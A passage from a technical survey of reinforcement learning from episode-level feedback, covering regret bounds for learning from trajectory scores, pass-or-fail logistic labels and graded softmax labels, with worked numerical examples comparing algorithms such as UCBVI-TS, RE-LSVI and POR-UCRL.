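The uncertainty about the average trajectory is thus at most the average uncertainty about trajectories. In each episode, the uncertainty about the actual trajectory may differ from this average. These differences have mean zero given the past, so they largely cancel, and their sum over N episodes is at most of order H√(N/λ), up to a logarithm. The ordinary lemma bounds the sum of the uncertainties about the actual trajectories.

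With λ = H, the uncertainties add up to order √(SAHN), and $l_N$ is of order √(SAH). Multiplying this sum by $l_N$ gives a regret of order SAH√N.

More state-action pairs mean more directions to test and a wider margin in each, so the agent needs more episodes before the loss bound becomes informative. In a task with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, with δ = 0.05 and λ = 20, l is about 87 after 10,000 episodes. The loss bound 2lw is then below the trivial 20 points only when w is below 0.114. Repeating one trajectory about 77 times brings w below that value for that trajectory. With 40 pairs to test, the agent needs roughly 3,000 episodes before the bound is informative everywhere.

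### Observed rather than expected counts

An agent that knows the transition probabilities could regress the scores on the expected counts $c_\pi$ instead of the observed counts, but this would add noise, because random variation in the agent's path would also move the score away from its predicted mean. For a total between 0 and 20, the standard deviation can be as high as 10 points, compared with 2.2 when the regression uses the observed path. In the example with two rooms, an agent that uses observed counts can learn which room is better from a score of 5 in the first and 3 in the second. With only expected counts, it would have to treat both scores as noisy measurements of the same average.

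Another advantage, which Efroni and colleagues emphasise, is that the same regression on observed counts works whether or not the agent knows the transition probabilities. If it doesn't know them, it can't compute $c_\pi$, and errors in an estimate of $c_\pi$ would enter the matrix $A_k$ and distort the reward estimate. The observed counts avoid these errors because they don't depend on an estimate of the transitions.

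### Why the optimistic rule is hard to compute

A task with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps has 4²⁰⁰ deterministic Markovian policies, a number with 121 digits. Ordinary planning uses dynamic programming to avoid listing them. It works backwards from the last step and finds the best action in each state, which is possible because, from a given state, later rewards do not depend on what the agent did earlier.

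The optimistic bonus depends on earlier steps. After 1,000 episodes of ac with λ = 1, the uncertainty is 0.71 for each of a and c alone, but 0.03 for ac. The agent can estimate the total score well, but not how it divides between the two offers. The bonus for c is therefore small after a and large after b. Separate bonuses for each step would add up to 1.41 for ac, and the agent would keep exploring a trajectory whose score it can already estimate well.

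The rule maximises a convex function over a convex set, which is NP-hard in general. Bandit methods for finite sets of options have regret that depends only on the logarithm of the number of options, but there are $A^{SH}$ deterministic policies. According to Efroni and colleagues, these methods would have guarantees similar to OFUL's and would be just as hard to run.

### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling represents uncertainty as random noise in the reward vector, so dynamic programming can compute the best policy. Before each episode k, the agent draws a noise vector ξ from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $v_k^2 A_{k-1}^{-1}$, where $v_k = \sqrt{9SAH \log(10kH^2/\delta)}$. It adds ξ to the reward estimate and plays the best policy for the resulting rewards.

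Each draw is an ordinary list of step rewards. It changes the value of a policy by $c_\pi^\top \xi$, which has standard deviation $v_k\, w_{k-1}(c_\pi)$. This is the same measure of uncertainty as in the optimistic rule. In the example with 1,000 episodes of ac, the draws for a and c have a correlation of about −0.999, so when the reward for a rises, the reward for c falls by nearly the same amount. The value of ac therefore hardly changes, while the values of ad and bc may rise or fall a lot.

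The regret bound for sampling is (SA)^{3/2}H√N, which is larger than the bound for optimism by a factor of √(SA). The agent chooses its policy after the draw, so it may favour directions in which the noise is large. The proof therefore has to allow for the length of the whole noise vector, which is about √(SA) times its typical size in any one direction. Efroni and colleagues ask whether the problem's structure might allow a better bound.

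Drawing the noise takes about (SA)³ operations, or 64,000 with 40 state-action pairs, while planning takes about 10,000 in the same task. A variant of the algorithm updates the matrix only when its determinant has grown by a chosen factor. With a factor of 2 and λ = 20, it makes at most about 760 updates in a million episodes, and updating less often changes only a smaller term of the regret bound. The agent still draws noise for every episode but repeats the slow matrix calculation only when the matrix is updated.

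### Unknown transitions

When the transition probabilities are also unknown, the agent estimates them by counting. Efroni and colleagues' algorithm for this case, UCBVI-TS, combines an optimistic method for transitions (UCBVI) with Thompson sampling for rewards. The reward for each state-action pair is now the sum of the least-squares estimate, the random draw, and a bonus of about H/√n after n visits to the pair. In a 20-step episode, ignoring a logarithmic factor, the bonus is 2 points after 100 visits and 0.2 after 10,000. The agent then plans in the estimated environment as though these rewards were real.

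A bonus for each step works here because the agent sees every transition separately. Unlike its uncertainty about rewards, its uncertainty about where an action leads does not depend on the rest of the trajectory.

If SA is at least H, the regret is of order S²A^{3/2}H^{3/2}√N. The table gives the three bounds for the task with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. Each bound becomes informative when it drops below the trivial bound of 20N.

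| Algorithm | Transitions | Regret bound | Informative after | Average loss at most 1 point after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic rule | known | SAH√N | 1,600 episodes | 640,000 episodes |
| Posterior sampling | known | (SA)^{3/2}H√N | 64,000 episodes | 26 million episodes |
| UCBVI-TS | unknown | S²A^{3/2}H^{3/2}√N | 13 million episodes | 5.1 billion episodes |

The full bounds give even larger numbers than these. The bound for the optimistic rule contains the factor log(NH/δ), which raises 1,600 episodes to about 600,000 when δ = 0.05 and the leading constant is 1. The bound for UCBVI-TS contains SA + H where the table has SA, which raises 13 million to about 29 million, and it also has a term that stays fixed as experience grows. The theorems show that regret grows like √N and only polynomially with the size of the task, but they can't be used to predict how long training will take.

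### How much of the regret is unavoidable

Efroni and colleagues compared the regret bound for their optimistic rule with the best possible regret for an SA-dimensional linear bandit. With noise of the size found in episode scores, the latter is of order SA√(HN), which is smaller than their bound by a factor of √H. They left open whether regret can be lower still for expected visit counts, which have much more structure than arbitrary vectors.

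The factor of √H comes from early episodes, when w can be as large as H/√λ. Raising λ to H² would keep w below 1, but it would also widen the ellipsoid through the term √(λSA), so the bound would stay at the same order. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, remove the factor by collecting data first. Their agent starts with a mixture of policies chosen by E-optimal experimental design, which measures the direction of the reward that is hardest to estimate as accurately as possible. It then follows the optimistic rule, and its regret is of order SA√(HN) when the transitions are known.

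Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend this method to linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features of state and action. A table of SA separate rewards is the special case d = SA. Their upper bound is of order d√(HN), and they prove a lower bound of the same order. (Both papers also study scores for parts of an episode.)

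The exploratory phase does not get longer as N grows, but it can be long. By the explicit formula that Liu and colleagues give, 40 pairs and δ = 0.05 require more than 400,000 episodes, even if the policies could measure all directions equally well. The design also requires every direction to be measurable. In the task with four trajectories, no mixture of policies reveals t, so the designer would first have to describe the task with three independent quantities instead of four rewards.

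A short calculation shows where a lower bound of d√(HN) on regret comes from. Suppose an agent makes d yes-or-no decisions in every episode, and each wrong decision lowers its expected score by a small amount Δ. Each score has noise of about √H, so after N episodes the agent can't reliably detect a difference much smaller than √(H/N). If Δ is about √(H/N), the agent keeps getting a fixed share of the d decisions wrong, so its regret is about d√(H/N) per episode and d√(HN) in total.

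The 20-step task with two actions per step works the same way, and learning from scores there is clearly worse than learning from step rewards. With step rewards, the agent could learn the better action at each step separately, with a total regret of order 20√N over N episodes. When it sees only scores, noise from the other 19 steps makes the two actions at each step harder to compare, and the regret rises to order 20√(20N). The agent then needs about 20 times as many episodes to reach the same average regret per episode.

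### A nearly optimal bound for unknown transitions

However, when the transitions are unknown, this disadvantage disappears from the leading term of the worst-case regret over all tasks with S states and A actions. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm whose regret for large N is of order √(SAH³N), up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm combines linear-bandit techniques with the structure of trajectory scores to get a tighter confidence region for the reward, and it uses a reference model of the transitions to guide exploration.

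*Nearly Optimal Policy Optimization with Stable at Any Time Guarantee* (2021) reports that the lower bound is the same expression for agents that see every step reward, in tasks where the transition probabilities may differ from step to step, and credits this result to Jin and co-authors (2018). The bound also applies to agents that see only scores, because scores contain less information than step rewards. So no algorithm can improve on Zhang and colleagues' order in this general class, except by logarithmic factors. In the hardest tasks, learning the transitions adds so much regret that the extra regret from inferring the rewards does not affect the order. In tasks with simple or known transitions, such as the 20-step example, the regret from inferring the rewards still matters.

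For 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the bound of Zhang and colleagues is about 566√N, compared with about 71,600√N for UCBVI-TS. This reduces the number of episodes needed for a given average loss by a factor of 16,000, for example from 5.1 billion to 320,000 for a loss of 1 point, again ignoring constants and logarithms. But Zhang and colleagues' bound is asymptotic, so it applies only once N is large enough. For step rewards, an existing algorithm achieves the optimal order from the first episode. A corresponding guarantee for scores would also have to hold from the first episode.

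The result also partly answers the question Efroni and colleagues left open about known transitions. If SA is larger than H², then √(SAH³N) is smaller than SA√(HN). With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the two are about 632√N and 1,265√N. An agent that knows the transitions can ignore that knowledge and run the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, so for large N the linear-bandit order can't be the best possible in such tasks. This is consistent with the lower bound of Liu and colleagues, which covers all linear MDPs with d features, including tasks with far more actions than features. The exact order for known transitions and a finite table of states remains open in general.

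If the transitions don't vary from step to step, the optimal order for step rewards is H√(SAN), as Efroni and colleagues report, which is a factor of √H below the bound of Zhang and colleagues. *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Lancewicki and Mansour, 2025) proves that the optimal order is H²√(SAN) when the transitions are known and rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes.

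### Large state spaces

Bounds that contain S, the number of states, become useless when S is very large, as it is for a robot with a camera. Cassel, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, replace the table of states with the d features of a linear MDP. The reward weights may differ at each step, so the agent has to infer dH weights from its scores. Neither the regret bound nor the computing time depends on the number of states.

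Their main algorithm, RE-LSVI (randomised ensemble least-squares value iteration), repeats these steps:

1. It joins the features from all H steps of each past episode into one vector of length dH and fits the reward weights to the scores by regularised least squares.
2. For each time step, it fits a second regression that predicts the value of the next state from the current features. This takes the place of a table of transition probabilities.
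3. It draws about log(N/δ) independent noise vectors for the reward weights, with more noise in directions that the scores have tested less.
4. For each noise vector, it works backwards from the last step. The value of an action is the perturbed reward plus the predicted value of the next state plus a bonus for uncertain transitions, and the algorithm clips the result to a wide range.
5. It compares the values that the different noise vectors give to the starting state, picks the highest and plays the corresponding policy for one episode.

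The clipping in step 4 addresses a problem with transition estimates from regression. Unlike estimates from a table, they can contain negative "probabilities" or probabilities that add up to more than 1, and errors can then grow exponentially as the calculation moves backwards. Algorithms for step rewards usually prevent this by clipping every value to the range from 0 to H.

With scores, such a cut would stop the noise in different steps from cancelling out. Suppose the last step is worth 1 point and the step before it is worth 0. A draw might add 3 points to the earlier step and take 3 from the last, which leaves the total at 1. If the algorithm then cuts the last step's value from −2 to 0, the total becomes 3, and a trajectory whose score the agent knows well looks better than it is. Cassel and colleagues therefore use limits that are symmetric around zero and much wider, roughly √d·H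 times the scale of the noise at the first step. They prove that, with high probability, the error is no larger than that of a process without clipping, in which the noise is unbiased.

Drawing several noise vectors also simplifies the proof. With a single draw, as in UCBVI-TS, the agent is optimistic in only some episodes, and the analysis has to handle the others separately. In a related proof that builds on the work of Efroni and colleagues, Liu and colleagues show that one draw overstates the value of a given policy with probability at least 12%. At that rate, the chance that none of 50 independent draws overstates it is about 0.2%. The agent plays the policy with the highest value among its draws, so it is optimistic in nearly every episode, and the short argument for the optimistic rule applies again.

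The regret of RE-LSVI is of order √(d⁵H⁷N), up to logarithms. With d = 10 features and H = 20 steps, this bound drops below the trivial bound of HN only after (dH)⁵, or 320 billion, episodes. Cassel and colleagues call it near-optimal because it grows as √N and depends polynomially on d and H, but the powers of d and H are probably far higher than necessary. *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists a bound equivalent to √(d³H⁴N) for LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm that sees every step reward. The RE-LSVI bound, which is for learning from episode scores, is larger by a factor of dH^{3/2}, or about 900 in this example. The 2020 paper also lists a bound equivalent to d√(H³N) for another algorithm, ELEANOR, but ELEANOR has to solve a complex optimisation problem before each episode.

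Cassel and colleagues also present REPO, which adjusts its policy gradually, like the policy-optimisation methods now common in practice, instead of planning afresh before each episode. It first explores the states for about √N episodes without regard to reward. It then combines the values from its noise vectors with a weighting scheme, whereas RE-LSVI picks the highest. Its regret also grows like √N, but with a higher power of H.

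Later work has narrowed part of the remaining gap. For unknown transitions, Liu and colleagues also sample several reward models, and their regret bound is of order d^{5/2}H²√N when rewards are at most 1 and the regularisation constant is 1. This is lower than the bound for RE-LSVI by a factor of H^{3/2}, but they assume that the reward weights are the same at every step, so there are only d weights to learn. With 10 features and 20 steps, their bound becomes informative after about 40 million episodes. It exceeds their lower bound of d√(HN) by a factor of (dH)^{3/2}, or about 2,800. That lower bound assumes known transitions, so part of the difference may be unavoidable when the transitions must be learned.

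## Pass-or-fail scores

An agent that receives only pass-or-fail labels can't use the linear regression of the previous section, because that method needs scores that are noisy sums of step rewards. Efroni and colleagues asked for an algorithm that could learn when the score depends on an underlying sum through a curve. Chatterji and colleagues found one for the logistic curve and proved that its regret grows like √N. Like the optimistic algorithm for sums, it fits the reward, adds a margin of error and plays the policy that then looks best. But the curve changes which policy is best, how much the agent learns from an episode and how hard it is to plan.

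### The hidden sum

In the logistic model introduced earlier, an episode passes with probability $\mu(w^\top \varphi(\tau))$, where $w^\top \varphi(\tau)$ is the hidden sum. The simplest feature vector has SAH entries, one for each combination of time step, state and action. An entry is 1 if its combination occurs in the episode and 0 otherwise, so each weight is the hidden reward of one combination. Features can also describe the whole trajectory, such as whether a robot folded the shirts before the socks.

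The theory assumes that φ(τ) has length at most 1 and that w has length at most B, a number the agent knows. Hidden sums then lie between −B and B, so with B = 2, pass probabilities range from 12% to 88%. The simplest features have length √H, so the designer has to divide them by √H and allow for larger weights.

Each pass probability corresponds to exactly one hidden sum, so a trajectory that passes 73% of the time has a hidden sum of 1. With unlimited labels, the agent could work out the hidden sum of every trajectory, and the reward would be as identifiable as it is from sums. This holds only if the judge follows the logistic curve. If a judge mistakenly failed one episode in twenty regardless of quality, every excellent trajectory would seem to have a hidden sum of about 2.9.

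### Pass probability against the hidden sum

An agent can try to pass as often as possible or to maximize the average hidden sum, and these goals can conflict. Suppose one policy always produces a hidden sum of 2, while another produces 5 or 0 with equal odds. The second has a higher average, 2.5, but it passes with probability 0.75 (the average of 0.99 and 0.50), compared with 0.88 for the first. Over 1,000 episodes, the first policy earns about 134 more passes on average, and the second earns 500 more points of hidden sum.

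Chatterji and colleagues measure regret in passes, which makes sense when the label is the goal itself, as when the clothes are either folded or not. Du and colleagues treat the label as evidence about the hidden sum behind it, which suits a user whose thumbs-up is a rough sign of how satisfied they are. They point out that regret bounds for the two formulations can't be compared directly. A regret of 100 means 100 lost passes in the first formulation and 100 lost points of the hidden sum in the second.

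The hidden sum is easier to plan for than the pass probability. When the sum is made up of a separate term for each step, ordinary dynamic programming finds the policy that maximises it, whereas an agent that maximises its pass probability may need to remember earlier steps.

### What memory is worth

The logistic curve bends upwards below zero and downwards above it. A gamble that averages zero therefore helps an agent that is behind and harms one that is ahead, as in the earlier example of the safe move and the gamble.

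A small example shows how much an agent can lose by forgetting its running total. Suppose a fair coin toss early in the episode sets the total to −2 or 2. Either way, the agent then reaches the same last state, where it can play safe or gamble, with equal chances of gaining or losing 1 point. It passes 50% of the time if it always plays safe, always gambles or chooses at random. An agent that remembers its total can gamble at −2 and play safe at 2, which raises its pass rate to 51.9%. Without memory, the agent passes about 195 fewer times in 10,000 episodes, and this loss grows in proportion to N however much the agent learns about the reward.

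This is a general problem. Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, prove that any method restricted to policies without memory can have linear regret when the reward depends on history. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

### How much a label reveals

Raising the hidden sum from 0 to 0.5 increases the pass probability from 50% to 62%, a difference the agent can detect within a few hundred episodes. Raising it from 6 to 6.5 reduces the failure rate from 2.5 to 1.5 per thousand, which the agent can detect only by waiting for rare failures and counting them.

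The slope of the logistic curve measures this sensitivity. At a hidden sum of $z$, the slope is $\mu'(z) = \mu(z)(1 - \mu(z))$, and its inverse is $e^z + e^{-z} + 2$. The table gives the number of episodes, about 4 divided by the slope, that an agent needs to estimate the hidden sum of a single trajectory with a standard error of 0.5.

| Hidden sum | Pass probability | Inverse slope | Episodes needed |
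|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 9.5 | 38 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 57 | 226 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 405 | 1,622 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2,983 | 11,932 |

Negative hidden sums need the same numbers of episodes, with near-certain failures in place of near-certain passes.

The curvature constant κ is the largest inverse slope that any trajectory and any allowed weights can produce:

$$\kappa = \max_{\tau}\ \max_{\|w\| \le B}\ \frac{1}{\mu'(w^\top \varphi(\tau))} .$$

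If some trajectory has features of length 1, κ equals $e^B + e^{-B} + 2$. (Chatterji and colleagues give $e^B$ as an upper limit, but this is right only up to a constant factor, since κ is 4 even when B is 0.)

How much this matters depends on the goal. If an agent confuses hidden sums of 4 and 4.5, its error is half a point when the goal is a high sum, but only 0.7 percentage points in the probability of passing when the goal is to pass. Du and colleagues prove that an exponential factor is unavoidable for the first goal, but their lower bound doesn't establish whether it is avoidable for the second. When the goal is to pass, poor information about near-certain episodes does harm mainly if the agent has to use it to predict less certain ones. For example, if its early attempts all have hidden sums near −6, it sees about one pass in 400 episodes and has little evidence about which changes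 would help. If the judge instead divides each episode into segments and labels each one separately, the exponent in the bounds of Liu and colleagues is the largest possible sum of one segment, so shorter segments make the exponential factor smaller.

### The optimistic score

Before each episode k, the agent fits the weights by regularised maximum likelihood. With $y_i = 1$ for a pass and 0 for a failure, it minimises

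$$-\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \Big[ y_i \log \mu(w^\top \varphi(\tau_i)) + (1 - y_i) \log\big(1 - \mu(w^\top \varphi(\tau_i))\big) \Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 .$$

The last term stops the weights from growing without limit. If a trajectory with a single feature equal to 1 has passed ten times out of ten, maximising the likelihood alone would make the weight infinite. With the last term, the estimate is about 1.63, which gives a pass probability of 84%.

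The agent then needs a margin of error. Let $\hat w_k$ be the fitted weights and let

$$u_k(\tau) = \sqrt{\varphi(\tau)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1} \varphi(\tau)}, \qquad \Sigma_k = \kappa I + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \varphi(\tau_i)\varphi(\tau_i)^\top .$$

This is the previous section's measure of uncertainty, with trajectory features in place of visit counts, so it is largest for unfamiliar trajectories. Chatterji and colleagues adapt a logistic bandit result by Russac and co-authors to show that, with high probability, the predicted pass probability of every trajectory is within $\sqrt{\kappa}\,\beta_k u_k(\tau)$ of the true one. The factor $\beta_k$ is of order $d^3 + B^{3/2}$, up to logarithms.

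The transition probabilities come from counts, as before. For a state-action pair with n visits, the transition bonus is

$$\xi_k(s,a) = \min\left\{ 2,\ 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \log \frac{6\,(SAH)^H (8NH^2)^S \log n}{\delta}} \right\},$$

where δ is the allowed probability of error. Pairs that the agent has never tried get the full bonus of 2. The logarithm grows in proportion to H + S, so the bonus is of order √((H + S)/n). With 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, it stays at 2 until the pair has had about 1,250 visits.

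The logarithm is large because the value of reaching a state here depends on how the agent got there, which isn't the case when rewards add up. The estimate of the next state must therefore be accurate enough for every possible history at once, and there can be as many as $(SA)^{H-1}$ histories. The margin depends only on the logarithm of that number, so the histories add only a term of order H inside the square root.

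The optimistic score of a trajectory combines all of this:

$$\min\left\{ \mu(\hat w_k^\top \varphi(\tau)) + \sqrt{\kappa}\,\beta_k u_k(\tau),\ 1 \right\} + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \xi_k(s_h, a_h) .$$

The cap is 1 because the probability of passing an episode cannot be higher. The agent plays the policy with the highest average optimistic score under the estimated transitions. This policy can use memory if necessary.

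The margin is far too wide for practical use. With d = 10, B = 2, N = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, $\beta_k$ exceeds one million by the last episode. For any trajectory whose features have length 1, the first part of the optimistic score stays at its cap of 1 throughout the 10,000 episodes. If all trajectories have features of this length, the labels do not affect the agent's choices, and it only looks for unfamiliar transitions. The agent would have to repeat one trajectory more than ten trillion times to bring the margin below 1.

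### The regret bound

As with sums, the loss in each episode is, with high probability, at most the amount by which the optimistic score overstates the chosen policy's pass probability. Adding up these amounts, Chatterji and colleagues obtain, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\left[ \sqrt{\kappa d}\,\big(d^3 + B^{3/2}\big) + H\sqrt{(H+S)SA} + H^2 \right]\sqrt{N} + (H+S)HSA .$$

The table gives the size of each term for 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps, 10 features and B = 2.

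| Term | Source of the loss | Size |
|---|---|---|
| √(κd)(d³ + B^{3/2})√N | unfamiliar trajectories | 9,787√N |
| H√((H + S)SA)√N | unfamiliar transitions | 693√N |
| H²√N | chance differences between actual and average trajectories | 400√N |
| (H + S)HSA | early visits, while the transition bonus is at its cap | 24,000 |

The elliptical potential lemma bounds the sum of the uncertainties $u_k$ to order √(dN). Multiplying this bound by √κ and $\beta_k$ gives the term in the top row.

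In the second row, the factor √((H + S)SA) comes from adding up the transition bonuses over all visits. The factor H appears because optimistic scores, which include the bonuses, can be as high as about 2H, so a mistaken transition can distort the optimistic value by that much. The proof seems to omit a factor of about √H here because it uses N as the total number of visits, whereas N episodes contain N(H − 1) steps with a transition bonus. Correcting this would raise 693 to about 3,000 but wouldn't change the dependence on N.

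In the example, the bound becomes informative after about 118 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Raising B from 2 to 6 increases that number to 4.3 billion, almost entirely because of its effect on κ.

### The search for the optimistic policy

The regret bound assumes that the agent can find the policy with the highest optimistic score. If the features can depend on the trajectory in any way, finding it by dynamic programming may require a separate entry for each history. In the same example, the agent could reach the last step with any of $40^{19}$ histories, a 31-digit number.

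Chatterji and colleagues therefore also study features that add up over the steps, so that $\varphi(\tau) = \sum_h \varphi_h(s_h, a_h)$. The agent can then summarise the past by its running hidden sum, which is enough to predict the pass probability. The uncertainty $u_k(\tau)$ is still not a sum over steps, so they replace it with the sum of the uncertainties for the individual steps. By the triangle inequality, this sum is at least $u_k(\tau)$, so the agent remains optimistic.

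It can be much larger, however, as in the earlier example of 1,000 episodes of ac. The excess is limited if the agent has gathered data in all directions. If features from different steps are orthogonal, the sum of the uncertainties exceeds $u_k(\tau)$ by at most a factor of

$$\sqrt{H\,\frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_k)}{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_k)}} ,$$

where the two eigenvalues measure how much data the agent has in the directions it has explored most and least.

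To keep this ratio down, the agent first builds a mixture of exploratory policies:

1. It finds the direction v in feature space that its data cover least.
2. It runs EULER, a standard algorithm for step rewards, with $v^\top \varphi_h(s,a)$ as the reward. The agent can compute this reward itself, so it needs no labels.
3. It plays the resulting policies to estimate their average features and adds these to its data.
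4. It repeats the search until every direction has enough data, which takes about d rounds, up to logarithms.

Afterwards, it plays this mixture in episode k with probability $1/k^{1/3}$ and otherwise follows the optimistic policy.

The exponent 1/3 balances two losses. If the agent explored with probability $1/k^a$, exploration would cost about $N^{1-a}$ episodes. The smallest eigenvalue would also grow like $N^{1-a}$ and the largest at most like N, so the ratio would be about $N^a$ and the oversized uncertainties would cost about $N^{1/2 + a/2}$. The two losses are equal when a = 1/3, and both are then of order $N^{2/3}$. The leading term of the regret bound is

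$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa H}\, d}{\omega}\,\big(d^3 + B^{3/2}\big)\, N^{2/3},$$

where ω measures how easily the agent can explore. Over a million episodes, $N^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and √N is 1,000.

The agent can now plan with a table, using running totals for the hidden sum, the trajectory uncertainty and the transition bonuses, each rounded to a fine grid. Working backwards from the last step, it finds the best action for every combination of state and rounded totals. A grid spacing of ε/(6H²) keeps the plan within ε of the best optimistic value. This approximation adds at most ε to the regret in each episode, so choosing ε = $1/N^{1/3}$ preserves the rate.

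The computing time is polynomial, but the table is enormous. With 20 steps, ε = 0.1 and totals between −2 and 2, each total has 96,000 possible values, so with 10 states the table has almost 9 quadrillion entries per step. The agent could leave out the total of the transition bonuses, because they simply add to the score and past ones don't affect which action is best. The table would still have about 92 billion entries per step.

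### How restrictive explorability is

The efficient algorithm assumes explorability, which requires features from different time steps to be orthogonal. Explorability also requires that, for every unit vector v, some policy satisfies $\mathbb{E}[v^\top \varphi(\tau)] \ge \omega$, where ω is positive.

Orthogonality means that different time steps can't share a feature. A driving agent could not use the number of collisions as a feature, because a collision at step 3 and one at step 7 would count towards the same entry. It would have to learn about collisions separately for each step. With one entry for each combination of step, state and action, the running example has d = 800, so the factor d³ in the regret bound is 512 million.

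The second requirement rules out any feature that is never negative, since no policy can make its average positive in the opposite direction. This excludes the simplest features, whose values are all ones and zeros. They also fail because moving reward from one step to another, as described earlier, leaves every hidden sum unchanged, so every policy averages exactly zero in the direction of that change.

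The requirement also restricts the tasks. It holds in every direction, including that of the true weights, so unless all weights are zero, some policy must have a positive average hidden sum, and some episodes must pass more than half the time. By the same argument in the opposite direction, some episodes must fail more than half the time. This excludes tasks in which even the best attempts usually fail, although these are where an agent most needs to explore. The designer also cannot add a constant feature to lower all pass probabilities, as is usual in logistic regression, because a constant feature is never negative.

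Some tasks qualify, such as one where the agent makes 20 choices between two actions and each choice adds 1/√20 or −1/√20 to its own feature. In this task, ω is 1/√20, or about 0.22. But reversing all 20 choices flips the sign of the hidden sum, so if one trajectory passes 90% of the time, its opposite must pass 10% of the time. Even in this simple task, the preliminary search takes about 64 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

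A weaker assumption might be enough. The proof that the search covers every direction uses only the squares of the averages, so the agent could search along both v and −v and keep whichever policy goes further. This should allow features that are never negative, if the designer removes redundant entries. The limit on the sum of uncertainties would still require orthogonality.

### Judges with internal states

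The logistic model describes a judge through a fixed list of features. Kausik and colleagues allow the judge to have an internal state that changes during the episode. A person reading a long text might become confused in one paragraph and amused in the next, and both reactions may affect the final verdict. In their model, the reward at each step is a function of the visible state s, the action a and a hidden reward-state u, which can depend on everything that has happened so far. The judge gives feedback at p of the H steps, and the probability that it is positive is a function of the reward. When p = 1, the only feedback can be a single label at the end of the episode.

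This model covers both objectives discussed above. If the reward is the pass probability, the agent maximises passes. If the reward is the hidden sum and the curve applies only to the feedback, the agent maximises the hidden sum.

The agent could treat the entire history as its state and use a standard algorithm, but the number of states would grow exponentially with H. Kausik and colleagues avoid this for the transitions, because the next visible state still depends only on the current state and action. Their algorithm POR-UCRL keeps one set of plausible transition probabilities and one set of reward functions that fit the feedback nearly as well as the least-squares fit. It plays the policy that is best under the most favourable combination. For scores given to single episodes, as opposed to comparisons, its regret is of order

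$$\left( pS\sqrt{HA} + \sum_h \sqrt{d_{E,h}\, d_{C,h}} \right)\sqrt{N},$$

where the sum runs over the steps with feedback. The theorem assumes that the reward-state is a fixed but unknown function of the visible history. The eluder dimension $d_{E,h}$ is roughly the number of histories an agent may have to score before it can predict the rest. The covering dimension $d_{C,h}$ is the logarithm of the number of reward functions needed to approximate all the candidates.

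For a single label and a hidden sum that is linear in d features, Kausik and colleagues set both dimensions to d. The bound is then of order (S√(HA) + d)√N, or about 99√N in the running example, compared with about 10,900√N for Chatterji and colleagues. Curvature may still matter, because the theorem assumes that the inverse of the feedback curve has a limited slope, and the displayed bound omits this limit. For the logistic curve, the limit is κ. POR-UCRL also searches over all policies with memory, so it saves episodes but not computing time.

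A richer model of the judge can also make learning impossible in practice. Kausik and colleagues give the example of a combination lock with H digits and A options for each. The reward depends on the whole combination. If feedback comes only at the end, the eluder dimension is at least $A^H - 2$, and every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{A^H N}$. With six digits and ten options for each, the agent may have to try a million combinations.

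If the lock can click after each correct digit, the agent can find the digits one at a time by testing at most 60 options, though it may need to repeat tests when clicks are faint. POR-UCRL doesn't use this structure, because it learns the reward for each step separately. Kausik and colleagues prove a better bound for GOLF, an existing algorithm that links the estimated values of successive steps. In that bound, the dimension for the lock with clicks is A instead of a number that grows like $A^H$.

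## Graded scores on several levels

A judge who gives grades can score a robot that drops one book above a robot that knocks over the whole shelf, while a pass-or-fail judge has to give both the same failing score. Elahi and colleagues extend the pass-or-fail approach of Chatterji and colleagues to L grades and state a regret bound that also grows like √N, up to logarithms. They give the agent the transition probabilities, so it only has to learn how the judge grades. However, their theorem relies on a condition that no set of graded episodes can meet.

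### The softmax model

With $w_i$ as the unknown weight vector for grade i, the judge gives a trajectory with features φ(τ) this grade with probability

$$P(y = i \mid \tau) = \frac{\exp(w_i^\top \varphi(\tau))}{\sum_{j=0}^{L-1} \exp(w_j^\top \varphi(\tau))} .$$

This formula, the softmax function, turns L hidden sums into L probabilities. With three grades and hidden sums of 0, 1 and 2, the probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%. The agent tries to maximise the expected grade, which is about 1.58 in this example.

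The objective treats grades as evenly spaced. A policy that earns 0 and 2 with equal odds counts as much as one that always earns 1, even if 0 means a crash. *UCB-based Algorithms for Multinomial Logistic Regression Bandits* (Amani and Thrampoulidis, 2021) uses the same kind of softmax for a user's reactions to an advertisement, such as clicking on it or asking never to see it again. The designer assigns a revenue to each reaction, and could similarly assign a value to each grade so that the grades need not be evenly spaced.

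The softmax model doesn't treat the grades as ordered, so a feature can make both the worst and the best grade more likely. This suits a driving style that judges either love or hate, but the agent has to learn a separate weight vector for almost every grade. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) predicts a single return for each piece of behaviour, and a higher return means a higher rating. Each rating class covers an interval of returns, and training pushes the predicted returns in a class towards the middle of its interval, according to *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026). A single return is easier to learn but can't represent a feature that makes both extremes more likely.

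Elahi and colleagues assume that φ(τ) has length at most 1, that each $w_i$ has length at most B/L, and that the agent knows B. A small B tightly restricts the judge. With L = 4 and B = 1, hidden sums lie between −0.25 and 0.25, so every grade has a probability between 17% and 35%, and expected grades lie between 1.26 and 1.74. With the same L, B must be at least 6.6 for a judge to give some trajectory the top grade 90% of the time.

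### From grades to a policy

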